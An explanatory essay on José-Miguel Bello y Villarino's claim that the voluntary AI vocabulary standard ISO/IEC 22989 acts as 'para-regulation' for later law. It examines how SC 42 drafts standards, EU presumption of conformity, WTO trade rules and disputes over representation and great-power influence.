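# José-Miguel Bello y Villarino on AI standards and the making of international law

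## Who is Bello y Villarino, and what are international AI standards?

José-Miguel Bello y Villarino is a Spanish diplomat and legal scholar who studies the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Sydney. He argues that the international law of AI has begun to take shape in a technical document that no state or company has to follow. In *Global Standard-Setting for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he made this argument about ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms that two private organisations in Geneva published in July 2022. He also criticised how those organisations handle representation and decision-making.

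He came to the subject from diplomacy. SRAP, an academic directory, lists work for the European Commission and the Council of the EU, and postings in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South-East Asia and Central America. His last post before Sydney was deputy head of mission in Islamabad, and he is still a member of Spain's Diplomatic Corps, on leave. His doctoral research was on corruption and international law, according to a University of Sydney biography. He is now a Senior Research Fellow at Sydney Law School and an Associate Investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which the Australian Research Council funds. His ADM+S profile also lists a research council fellowship for 2025 to 2027, in which he is working with the New South Wales anti-corruption commission on how public bodies should govern AI that they use against corruption.

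His writing on AI regulation starts from human rights. In 2022 he and Ramona Vijeyarasa published "International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge for the Pondering State" in the *Nordic Journal of Human Rights*. In 2023 he published the article on ISO/IEC 22989, which he wrote alone. That year the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, published *Standardisation, trust and democratic principles*, a long report on the international race to regulate AI that covers many of the same topics. APO, an Australian catalogue of policy research, lists the report under his name, but the report uses "we" throughout, so it is safer to credit its arguments to the report than to him alone. APO lists "What role for standards and assurance in regulating artificial intelligence in Australia?", a working paper on whether Australia should copy the European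 approach to standards, under both his name and Fiona Haines's. He has also written two commentaries for the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank. In one, he dismisses the outcome of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". The other is more hopeful and discusses an AI treaty that the United States and the EU had just signed.

### What a technical standard does

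A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out definitions, requirements or methods for common and voluntary use. Standards set the dimensions of bank cards and A4 paper, for example. A manufacturer who ignores a standard breaks no law but may be unable to sell the product.

The United States Studies Centre report gives four traditional purposes for standards. A standard can make parts from different makers work together, such as a plug and a socket. It can reduce the number of competing designs, so that firms make more units of each at lower cost. It can convey information about a technology, so that buyers know what a label means. And it can set a minimum level of quality or safety. The report disputes the traditional view that these purposes are neutral and mainly economic, on the ground that standards also contain judgements about which risks matter.

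For AI, the informational purpose comes first. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, the company that sells it and the regulator that inspects it may all want the system to be "reliable" or free of "bias", but mean quite different things. The terms need definitions before anyone can test for the properties, so foundational standards fix the vocabulary and concepts on which more detailed standards build. One foundational standard, ISO/IEC 22989, describes what robustness means for an AI system, among other things. A more detailed standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, sets out a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves as specified.

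One might expect the vocabulary to come first and the methods afterwards. In AI, the report observes, committees developed both at the same time.

### ISO, IEC, ITU and SC 42

The "two private organisations" are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO dates from 1947. According to iTeh Standards, which sells standards, it brings together experts from more than 170 member countries. Its members are national standards bodies, often private, that each represent a country. For example, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States, and the British Standards Institution represents the United Kingdom. IEC has a similar structure and covers electrical and electronic technology.

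Governments have a more direct role in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the third large standards organisation in Geneva. It is a public body whose member states vote on its texts. According to the United States Studies Centre report, a national body in ISO and IEC must be active in a working group to vote there, and most texts pass by consensus. A foreign ministry that dislikes an ISO draft must therefore work through its national standards body, which might not take instructions from it.

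ISO and IEC share a committee on information technology, JTC 1. At a meeting in Vladivostok, JTC 1 created a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, which held its first session in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 writes AI standards and advises the many other ISO and IEC committees that cover products now containing AI, from medical equipment to road vehicles. ANSI runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab chairs it, with a term that ISO lists as lasting until the end of 2027. Working groups draft the standards. In November 2024, the convener of Working Group 1, which is responsible for foundational standards, was Canadian, and the conveners of the other four main groups came from the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

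The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO, the World Trade Organization, the ITU and the European Commission have liaison status with SC 42, so they can take part in its discussions but not vote. This means the people who draft intergovernmental texts on AI and the people who write the standards can easily follow each other's work.

### From proposal to published standard

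A standard begins as a project proposal, which the national bodies in the subcommittee accept or reject by ballot. A working group then writes the text under a project editor. In 2020, the editor for ISO/IEC 22989 was Wei Wei, from Germany. The national bodies comment on successive committee drafts until the committee reaches consensus. In ISO's usage, consensus means that no important participant maintains its opposition, but it does not require unanimity.

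The draft international standard then goes to the wider membership. According to ISO (2026), it passes if at least 75 per cent of the member bodies casting a vote approve it. A final draft goes to a confirmation vote at the same threshold before publication. No parliament debates the text at any stage, and no government ratifies it.

ISO reminds voters on the cover of its drafts that these may become "standards to which reference may be made in national regulations". The notice appears, for example, on ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the draft of a first amendment to ISO/IEC 22989.

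### What ISO/IEC 22989 contains, and how it has changed

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) is 60 pages long and, unlike most ISO documents, free, according to its catalogue entry. SC 42 backed a request to make it free in April 2023. Its stated scope is modest. According to the text accompanying the 2023 European edition, it "establishes terminology for AI and describes concepts in the field of AI", for use in other standards and in communication among interested parties. Companies, government agencies and charities can use it.

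It opens with definitions grouped by subject: AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision. A longer part explains concepts, including the difference between general and narrow AI, the main kinds of machine learning, and the degrees of autonomy a system can have. This part also names the parties around an AI system: providers, producers, customers, partners and "AI subjects", the drafters' term for people a system affects. Another part sets out the life cycle of an AI system, beginning with inception, followed by design and development.

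The treatment of trustworthiness is the most politically sensitive. The drafters broke it down into properties such as reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, transparency, and bias and fairness, and defined it overall as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". That definition leaves open whose expectations count and whether they are decent. The United States Studies Centre report found only one reference to human rights in the text, as one of several frameworks that "can help" to describe values, and took this as a sign that the drafters had avoided contentious matters. A vague definition can still have consequences, but the text contains very few rules that a developer could obey or break.

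The standard has changed little since 2022. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, adopted it unchanged as a European standard in June 2023. Their members, the standards bodies of 34 countries, had until that December to give it national status and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies in those countries remained free to ignore it. ISO and IEC issued a corrected version in December 2025, which still counts as the first edition. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian printing from July, has the same contents list.

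Larger changes are planned. The vocabulary came out four months before ChatGPT and had no entry for "large language model". The first amendment would define that term, along with generative AI, foundation model (a model that developers can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks), prompt, token and transformer. It would also add a short passage on AI alignment, which the drafters describe as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German standards body's entry for the amendment, dates the start of the project to May 2024. National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2025, and the European catalogue gives March 2027 as the publication date. If that date holds, the standard vocabulary will have gone more than four and a half years without defining AI's best-known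 technology. SC 42 registered a second amendment in October 2025, before voting on the first amendment's draft had closed.

The delay could strengthen or weaken Bello y Villarino's argument. A vocabulary that changes slowly gives later lawmakers stable terms to build on, but it may be out of date by the time they need it.

### Treaties, soft law and private standards

A treaty binds the states that join it. The main one on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. *5 Strategies to Spur an Inclusive Global AI Governance*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, notes that the Council's 46 member states and observers such as Canada did most of the negotiating.

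Soft law consists of instruments, such as recommendations and declarations, that states adopt without taking on a legal duty. The OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2019 and updated in 2024, is an example. If a government endorses it and then does nothing, other governments may ask awkward questions, but they cannot take it to court.

ISO/IEC 22989 is a private standard. States did not adopt it at all; national standards bodies did.

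Usage is inconsistent. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Navigating diverse global AI regulation*, counts technical standards as a kind of soft law. A paper on the website of the Federal Court of Australia, *Emerging technologies and international frameworks*, calls the OECD recommendation an "intergovernmental standard". There is good reason to distinguish technical standards from recommendations. When a state adopts a recommendation, its own representatives have accepted the text, even if only politically, whereas an ISO standard can come into use in a country whose government took no part in writing it and perhaps never read it.

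Bello y Villarino wrote in 2023 that, of the several international attempts to write rules for AI, only the joint work of ISO and IEC had delivered a text "with global character". But the United States Studies Centre report of the same year describes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI as the only global instrument on the subject. The two statements are compatible only if "global" means something different in each, perhaps a shared technical language in the first and the agreement of states in the second.

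A voluntary standard can acquire legal force when a government refers to it in regulations, either making it compulsory or treating it as one sufficient way to comply, as the Ada Lovelace Institute explains in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* This works most naturally for a standard full of requirements, but ISO/IEC 22989 is mostly definitions. Bello y Villarino's claim is also about international law, where no single legislature can write such a reference. He calls the standard's role para-regulation, meaning norms that stand outside the law but mark boundaries for later law.

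## How can a voluntary standard shape later law?

In the abstract of his article, Bello y Villarino gives a two-part definition of para-regulation. ISO/IEC 22989 clearly meets the first part because it is outside the law and binds nobody. The second part is a prediction that later lawmakers will work within boundaries the standard has set.

A text counts as soft law because the states that adopted it chose not to bind themselves, whereas para-regulation depends on what happens after a text is adopted. One text could be both, and the OECD recommendation on AI might well be. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Burri summarises the usual scheme, in which international law comes from treaties and custom, and lawyers treat norms made in other ways as mere guidance or as irrelevant. ISO/IEC 22989 fits badly into this scheme. The term para-regulation covers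 norms that lack legal status but may still matter to the law.

In the abstract, Bello y Villarino writes that the standard "sets a pathway for future regulation of AI internationally", which would include similar national laws as well as treaties. He does not claim there that the standard is already international law de facto. Showing that would require governments that follow it as if they had to, or tribunals that hold them to it. "Pathway" is also a weaker word than "boundaries", because it suggests making one direction easier without ruling out others. Most of the ways a standard might influence law seem to have this weaker effect.

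The abstract does not explain how a voluntary standard influences later law. The United States Studies Centre report of the same year does, but it uses his term more loosely. It describes a "responsible AI Network" that Australia's National AI Centre set up as "para-regulatory", and it is hard to see what later law such a network would limit.

### What a regulator gets from the definition of trustworthiness

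A health ministry could require every AI system that reads hospital scans to be trustworthy, and copy the definition of trustworthiness from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way".

The ministry benefits in several ways. The word "verifiable" means that a supplier must produce evidence. Because the rule depends on what people expect of each system, it can cover both a tumour detector and an appointment scheduler. Foreign suppliers may already use the term in this sense. The ministry also avoids an argument about values. *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* describes this as part of the attraction of standards, which seem to offer a neutral way to proceed where people disagree about what is right. The essay argues, however, that people construct standards and that the neutrality is an illusion.

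The definition provides no way to settle conflicts between stakeholders. The standard counts anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it as a stakeholder, so it includes patients as well as hospitals, but it does not rank them. For example, a supplier might prove that its detector finds as many tumours overall as the hospital expected, even though it misses twice as many among patients from one ethnic minority. The detector would then meet the hospital's expectations but not the patients', and the ministry could not use the definition to decide whether the system is trustworthy.

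A human right would settle more of this. For example, a right against discrimination protects patients regardless of what anyone expected, even if they have learned to expect poor care. But the standard mentions human rights only as an optional aid.

Some people would defend the vagueness. The United States Studies Centre report describes a technique that uses sonar from smart speakers to recognise people by their heartbeat. One country might regard that as intolerable surveillance, while another with severe winters might use it to find people in snowstorms. A definition based on expectations can accommodate both countries, as a worldwide standard may need to. The ministry can also add a duty of equal treatment to its own rule, but it might copy the definition and assume that this is enough.

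### Anchoring

The report's first explanation of how standards influence later law comes from psychology. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. The arbitrary starting number had pulled their guesses towards it. According to the report, definitions of "trustworthiness", "explainability" and AI itself are likely to have a similar effect. Once a definition exists, later drafters will find it hard to write one that is completely separate.

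Applying the experiment to lawmaking is a large extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects guessed a number on their own, whereas legislative drafters have months to work, get legal advice and answer to politicians. The report offers no evidence of anchoring in lawmaking.

Another reason to expect the same result is that copying a standard takes little work and is easy to defend. Sometimes a legislature asks for it. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, to produce definitions of safety, bias, explainability and other aspects of trustworthiness that "align with international standards, as appropriate". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, draws heavily on the ISO and IEC terminology standards, as the Ada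 Lovelace Institute noted that April.

On trustworthiness, though, NIST went beyond stakeholder expectations and listed the qualities a system should have, beginning with "valid and reliable" and including safety, transparency, respect for privacy and control of harmful bias. So an agency instructed to align with international standards could adopt much of their vocabulary and still define the central idea in its own way.

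ISO/IEC 22989 has defined an AI agent since 2022 as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. Yet *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that there is still no internationally agreed definition. The 2022 wording was evidently not generally accepted once companies began selling agents built on language models. But the same paper expects the revision of ISO/IEC 22989 to address the definition, which suggests that lawyers may value the standard more as a place to look for definitions than for any particular wording.

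### The cost of departing from a shared term

The United States Studies Centre report applies the economic idea of network effects to definitions. A definition, like a telephone, becomes more useful as more people use it. If ten health ministries use the ISO definition of trustworthiness, suppliers prepare one set of evidence for all ten, and auditors learn one method. An eleventh ministry that writes its own definition creates extra paperwork for suppliers and can learn less from the other ten. Each new law that uses the ISO definition makes it harder to depart from.

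This is plausible, but differences in wording are easier to work around than incompatible plugs. Statutes routinely open with definitions that override the ordinary meanings of words, and the burden of the difference falls mostly on companies rather than legislators. NIST's own work gives some idea of how large that burden is. The agency needed only a table to connect, at least on paper, its framework's terms with those of the OECD recommendation and the EU's proposed AI law. It matched its "valid and reliable" to "robustness" in the OECD recommendation and "technical robustness" in the EU proposal.

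NIST drew up that table because, as the report explains, other countries will adopt a voluntary framework only if it also meets the requirements of more binding rules. NIST was therefore adapting a voluntary text to laws it expected, which is the reverse of the influence Bello y Villarino describes.

Network effects also favour the most widely used text, which may not be ISO's. The OECD adopted its recommendation three years before ISO/IEC 22989 appeared, and Gilbert + Tobin describe regulatory approaches around the world as largely centred on the OECD's principles.

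### Public procurement

A government can make a standard compulsory in practice without passing a law, by refusing to buy anything that does not follow it. A US executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to keep using voluntary consensus standards for AI where these were available and practicable. According to the United States Studies Centre report, if procurement rules systematically required such standards, companies that depend on government contracts would have to comply. Many would find it cheaper to build one version for all customers than to maintain two, so the government's standard would spread to private buyers. The report presents this as a possibility and gives no case where it has happened with AI.

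A hospital can ask a supplier for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation manages its AI systems, though it cannot sensibly ask a supplier to comply with a list of definitions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the certifiable international standard that people cite most often in discussions of compliance. The standard takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, so a ministry that bought only from certified suppliers would adopt the ISO vocabulary without debating it.

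It might also import a view of whose risks matter. According to the same paper, ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas a draft European standard on quality management addresses risks to people outside the organisation. A supplier could be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 and still have paid little attention to the patients whose tumours its system misses.

The report suggests that Australia could combine procurement clauses with lenient treatment by courts and regulators, for example by limiting a company's liability for harm if its system met the chosen standards. That would bring the standard much closer to law. It would also have drawbacks, which the report illustrates with an imaginary mining robot that a Chinese company developed in Africa without properly recording its tests in real conditions. Australian buyers might have to reject the robot, and miners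 would then keep doing the dangerous work themselves.

### Presumption of conformity in EU law

Standards bodies know that governments use their work. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Standards and Regulations* (2022), which appeared two months after ISO/IEC 22989, summarises an advisory group's investigation of how standards are used in regulations. The EU has the most developed system for using standards in this way.

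The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states what providers of AI systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard and specifies which legal provisions it should support. European committees write the standard and include an annex that matches its clauses to those provisions. The Commission appoints consultants to check the match. After the national standards bodies approve the standard, the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

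The citation gives the standard its legal effect, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A provider that follows a cited standard can claim a presumption of conformity with the corresponding legal requirements. It still has to comply with the law, but the burden of proof shifts in its favour, and it no longer has to defend its own methods "line by line". The standard remains voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to produce its own proof of compliance.

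Europe's standards organisations adopted ISO/IEC 22989 in 2023, but it cannot have this effect unless the Commission cites it. Even then, a definition gives a provider very little to conform to. ISO/IEC 22989 is more likely to shape law through other documents. A harmonised standard can take its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, and the Vienna Agreement lets European committees work in parallel with ISO and IEC. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards import or refer to global clauses where possible. *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes private standard-setters who write detailed rules under the AI Act while coordinating with ISO and IEC.

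The annex gives some protection against a bad import. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, so a clause that tested a scan reader only against the hospital's expectations would be hard to match to the Act's provisions. Where European law imposes duties that have no global counterpart, Bisconti and Galisai want the match to be traceable clause by clause.

### The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade

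Procurement rules and the AI Act are national or European law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) is a treaty, so it matters more for a claim about international law. It favours international standards as one way to stop governments from using product rules to keep out foreign goods.

The United States Studies Centre report quotes paragraph F of the agreement's code for standards bodies, which tells them to base their own standards on international ones unless those would be "ineffective or inappropriate". On this basis, the report warns that countries could have to accept AI systems that comply with international standards even if the systems breach domestic ones.

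Paragraph F does not support that, because it is about how standards bodies write voluntary standards, and a product that fails a voluntary domestic standard is still legal to sell. Governments also have only a limited duty to make standards bodies obey the code. Under Article 4, as Du explains in *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, they must ensure that central government bodies comply, but for non-governmental bodies they need only take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them". This weaker duty applies to ANSI, the private body that represents the United States in ISO.

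Article 2.4 is a better basis for the argument. It applies to governments' technical regulations, meaning product rules that companies must obey. Where a relevant international standard exists, governments "shall use" it, or the relevant parts, as a basis for their regulations, according to the treaty text in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. The wording is softer in the WTO's introductory page, *Technical barriers to trade*, which says the agreement "strongly encourages" governments to do so.

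The leading case on Article 2.4 is about a definition. EU law reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one European species. The Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of food standards, allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru, which wanted to sell its own species this way, complained. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used the Codex standard as a basis for its law, and the EU changed the law the following year. A voluntary definition had limited binding law, which is what Bello y Villarino means by para-regulation. However, governments run the Codex commission, while ISO and IEC are private.

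ISO/IEC 22989 would probably qualify as an international standard under the TBT Agreement, whose definition of a standard expressly includes documents that deal only with terminology for a product or production method. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to all WTO members. The dolphin programme did not meet this test because new countries needed an invitation to join. ISO and IEC are open to national bodies from any WTO member.

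The Appellate Body also relied on six principles that a WTO committee agreed in 2000, including transparency, openness, consensus and attention to developing countries (reprinted in the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, 2014). Delimatsis (2018), in *Global Standard-Setting 2.0*, argues that the WTO has become the de facto judge of whether international standards are legitimate. A government that disliked ISO/IEC 22989 could therefore try to turn complaints about how it was drafted into a legal argument.

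A health ministry might not need to base its rules on the ISO definition of trustworthiness. Suppose it bans scan readers that perform much worse for some ethnic groups, and an exporting country complains that the ministry should have relied on the definition. Under the sardines ruling, the exporting country has to show that the definition would be effective and appropriate for the ministry's purpose. If that purpose is to protect patients from discrimination, a definition based on expectations does not obviously achieve it. The ministry could also adopt the definition and add its own rule on equal performance without creating a conflict. The Codex standard in the sardines case was specific enough for EU law to contradict it, but the ISO definition is so loose that only a very unusual regulation would contradict it.

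The TBT Agreement is also limited to products, so it applies to an AI system inside a scanner or a car. A credit-scoring service that a foreign company supplies online falls mainly under a separate agreement on services, which has weaker provisions on standards. The report confines its example to a standard embedded in a covered product. The TBT Agreement also excludes government purchasing specifications. A procurement agreement that only some WTO members have joined requires public buyers to base those specifications on international standards where appropriate.

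Even if the exporting country won its WTO case, the losing government would not be forced to change its rule. It could instead offer compensation or face retaliatory tariffs. It could also often stall the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019.

The agreement is more likely to influence governments through incentives and procedural duties. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and serves one of the aims named in the treaty, such as health or safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Human rights are not among the named aims. Under Article 2.9, a government whose draft regulation departs from the relevant international standard, and could significantly affect trade, must notify other members and consider their comments. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade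 Law* reports that governments have already notified AI regulations to the WTO's TBT committee. A ministry that rejected the ISO definition in a product rule might have to explain its choice to the committee, but it would not have to let the scanners in.

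## Who writes the standards, and what does he object to?

A government that rejects the ISO definition of trustworthiness may have to justify its choice to other governments, so it matters who wrote the definition and how. In his abstract, Bello y Villarino calls the arrangements for making such standards "far from ideal" in both representation and decision-making procedures. He thinks these flaws matter more because the main international players may end up in "regulatory confrontation". If the United States, the EU and China want different rules for AI, whoever has the most influence over the vocabulary gains an advantage before any treaty talks begin.

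The abstract does not develop either objection. The fuller criticism is in the United States Studies Centre report of the same year.

### Why one vote each does not give equal influence

Each national body in ISO has one vote. The report calls these rules "democratic in appearance" because almost all decisions depend on the support of national bodies from a handful of countries.

Taking part in SC 42 is expensive. It meets twice a year, usually for a week or more, and its working groups confer remotely between meetings. The first four meetings were in Beijing, Sunnyvale, Dublin and Tokyo. National bodies need experts with time to read and debate drafts, and they find most of them in companies. Companies pay for their experts' time because a firm whose methods become the standard saves money, while its rivals may have to redesign their products. Countries that only import AI have less to gain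 from taking part, and patients whose scans an AI system reads have no employer to send them to the meetings.

In December 2020, while SC 42 was drafting ISO/IEC 22989, ISO listed 31 participating members of the subcommittee and 16 observers. ISO has more than 170 members, so fewer than one in five participated fully. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the 13 conveners who led SC 42's working groups and joint groups in November 2024 came from 11 countries. One was from South Africa and none were from Latin America.

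More recent attendance lists for the parent committee, JTC 1, also suggest that poorer countries find it hard to attend regularly, though two meetings are too few to establish a trend. Zimbabwe attended the November 2025 meeting in Chengdu as a participating member, and Tanzania attended as an observer (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). Neither is listed for the São Paulo meeting six months later, which was attended by 25 participating members and one observer, Peru (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries there.

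Defenders of ISO can reply that many intergovernmental talks involve a narrower range of countries than ISO does. The OECD has 38 members, all liberal democracies, and the Council of Europe's members and observers did most of the work on its AI treaty. China and India belong to neither organisation, but both supplied project editors to SC 42. UNESCO was more inclusive than any of these bodies, since its members, including China, approved its AI recommendation by consensus.

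That reply is about the number of countries, but the objection is also about who speaks for each one. A diplomat answers to a government, while an expert on loan from a company may answer mainly to the company. SC 42 partly makes up for this with its non-voting liaison organisations. It had 21 in November 2024, and ISO listed 29 by mid-2026, including Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. The list includes MedTech Europe, which represents the medical technology industry, but no patients' organisation.

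### Would the ITU be fairer?

At the ITU the members are states, and the report argues that this gives the Global South a voice it lacks in ISO and IEC. The benefit is limited because poorer countries often only choose between proposals from the EU, the United States and China. Companies and larger states can also court their votes for reasons unrelated to the proposal. The report warns that some countries may back a text they lack the expertise to fully understand, which would make the standard appear to have broad international support.

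Early in 2021, the US State Department publicly took credit for coordinating a block at the ITU on proposed standards, which it said would have allowed uses of facial recognition that could threaten human rights. The report treats this as its clearest example of US intervention, but it is poor evidence about ISO, where the State Department has no vote. It also complicates the complaint about great powers, because a great power used its influence to block standards it considered a threat to human rights.

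### Consensus, secrecy and speed

SC 42 settles most questions by consensus. This can protect small countries better than majority voting, since one determined national body can hold up a text. To do so, it has to be present and follow the drafts closely. Countries outside SC 42 can vote when the draft goes to ISO's wider membership, but by then the subcommittee has made the main choices.

Outsiders cannot easily follow those choices, because ISO keeps the subcommittee's working documents behind a login. The report contrasts this with NIST, which held online workshops open to anyone when it wrote its AI Risk Management Framework. Officials from Australia, Japan and the EU spoke at the workshops, and many of the significant written comments came from abroad. NIST, a US government agency, was more open to outsiders than the international committee, though foreign participants had no vote on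 the final text.

In a related dispute over access to finished standards, the EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that the European Commission should have released harmonised standards that a non-profit group had requested. Gornet (2024) argues in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the case raises questions about democracy inside standards organisations. ISO/IEC 22989 is free to read, so the complaint about secrecy applies to how it was drafted.

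The history of ISO/IEC 22989 does not support the common argument that standards are faster to make than legislation. The EU began relying heavily on standards in the 1980s, partly in the hope that they would be quicker and more flexible. SC 42 had a first working draft of ISO/IEC 22989 by October 2018 and published the standard in July 2022, almost four years later. The Commission proposed the much more contentious AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. This comparison is slightly unfair to ISO because it leaves out the Commission's preparatory work.

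Expertise is a better defence. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that governments can work with standards bodies to draw on industry's technical knowledge, which lets them regulate complex technologies without specific expertise of their own. This is persuasive for a method of testing neural networks, but much less so for deciding whose expectations make a system trustworthy, because an engineer has no special authority on that question. Gornet similarly argues that technical standards can encourage good practice but cannot certify that a system respects fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to judge them.

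SC 42 took on ethical questions as well as technical ones. Its original programme of work excluded "societal concerns", but at its first meeting, in April 2018, it asked for that exclusion to be removed. A year later it approved a project on ethics and societal concerns under a Swedish editor. It was probably better for a committee of technical experts to address ethical questions than to ignore them, but doing so made the issue of representation more pressing.

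### How much influence do the great powers have?

**The United States.** ANSI runs the secretariats of both SC 42 and its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (*JTC 1 Business Plan 2025*, 2025). The United States Studies Centre report argues that SC 42's secretariat is more important than its chair and that the US government is clearly supporting ANSI's efforts. It describes a channel through which a US agency could shape SC 42's work in coordination with Japan, EU members and, to some extent, Australia. Some of the evidence is public, namely ANSI's presentations at NIST's workshops, but the report gives no source for the "internal coordination" it mentions between ANSI and NIST.

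Project editors, who manage the drafts, are another possible source of influence. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects. Four of the posts went to people from the United Kingdom, two each to Germany and France, and one each to India, Japan and China. None went to an American, although the United States may have had great influence over SC 42.

The US government's current attitude to standards bodies is harder to judge. South Centre's *The AI Race* (2025) describes the US approach to AI as market-driven and largely deregulatory, but deregulation need not mean less interest in standards. The United States Studies Centre report explains that Washington promoted voluntary standards because it had no federal AI law and little prospect of passing one. ANSI still held SC 42's secretariat in 2026, but that is not evidence of the administration's attitude.

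The report's most striking example of Chinese influence is Wael Diab, whom it describes as a senior director at Huawei when he won the contested chair of SC 42. It suggests that this influence could partly explain why the definition of trustworthiness is vague and the text barely mentions human rights. This suggestion is weak because JTC 1 lists Diab under the United States, with ANSI as his national body, and the report itself describes the chair as mainly a moderator. Consensus is a simpler explanation, because countries that disagree about values can most easily agree on wording that leaves values out. The example better supports the objection about representation, because if a Chinese company's employee can sit for the United States, counting countries reveals little about whose interests are represented.

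China's government helps pay for its companies' experts to attend standards meetings, which the report says has brought success in other fields, such as 5G. By 2020, China had also signed 85 agreements on technical standards with 52 countries. But after what it calls a "cursory analysis" of the texts, the report concludes that the agreements are more likely to open export routes for Chinese products than to oblige anyone to adopt Chinese standards. It found no significant record of China getting its policy aims into the foundational AI standards. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* looks at China's position more broadly and has a chapter on "China's rise and Western malaise at the ISO and IEC".

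In a 2025 thesis at Central European University, Tripathi finds that coalitions of democracies have put fundamental-rights language into most new AI standards, but that authoritarian-leaning proposals persist in surveillance-heavy areas. If this is right, the single mention of human rights in ISO/IEC 22989 is no longer typical.

The European Commission has complained that other regions were taking the lead in technical committees on sensitive subjects such as facial recognition. It planned a High-Level Forum to coordinate European interests, and agreed through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council to share information on technical proposals with the United States. Each EU member state also has its own national body, an advantage that the United States Studies Centre report does not discuss. EU countries therefore accounted for 10 of the 25 participating members at São Paulo, while the United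 States and China had one each.

### Did the US framework shape the ISO definition?

The report finds ISO/IEC 22989 fairly neutral on the surface but finds signs of US influence in the details, because all the attributes of trustworthiness in the standard's definition also appear in NIST's framework.

This is hard to accept because NIST began developing its framework in mid-2021, when the ISO vocabulary had been in draft for more than two and a half years, and published it six months after the ISO standard. NIST could have been following ISO, as its instructions from Congress encouraged. Both could also have drawn on the OECD's 2019 recommendation, which covers robustness, safety, security, transparency and accountability.

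Americans could still have influenced the ISO text before NIST started its own. In October 2018, SC 42 appointed an American, Orit Levin, to edit a separate report on trustworthiness in AI, and some of that work may have been used in the vocabulary. That would be a kind of US influence, but the resemblance to NIST's framework would not prove it. The resemblance is also incomplete, since the standard's longer discussion of trustworthiness includes controllability, a quality NIST does not list. The comments that national bodies made on early drafts would be much better evidence.

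### Is failing to regulate AI a breach of human rights?

If private committees are poorly placed to decide questions of value, governments might have to decide them. A year before his article on standards, Bello y Villarino argued with Vijeyarasa, in *International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence, and the Challenge for the Pondering State* (2022), that a state already violates human rights law if it fails to set binding rules for AI.

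They start from the established principle that states must protect people from harm by private parties as well as by officials. Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to adopt the laws needed to give effect to its rights and to provide a remedy when someone violates them. Some governments assume that existing liability law is enough for AI, but the authors doubt that anyone has checked. They also reject self-regulation, because questions about AI's risks "cannot be addressed by the operators alone".

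One of their examples is VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to assess whether a violent partner will attack again. Officials accepted about 95 per cent of its recommendations. In 2020, a court ruled that the state had to compensate the family of Stefany González Escarramán, whose former partner murdered her after she was refused a restraining order on the basis of a VioGén assessment. The system used conventional statistics, and in tests an AI version was more accurate, perhaps by 10 or 15 per cent. The case supports rules on responsibility but also shows that delaying an AI system can leave people less safe.

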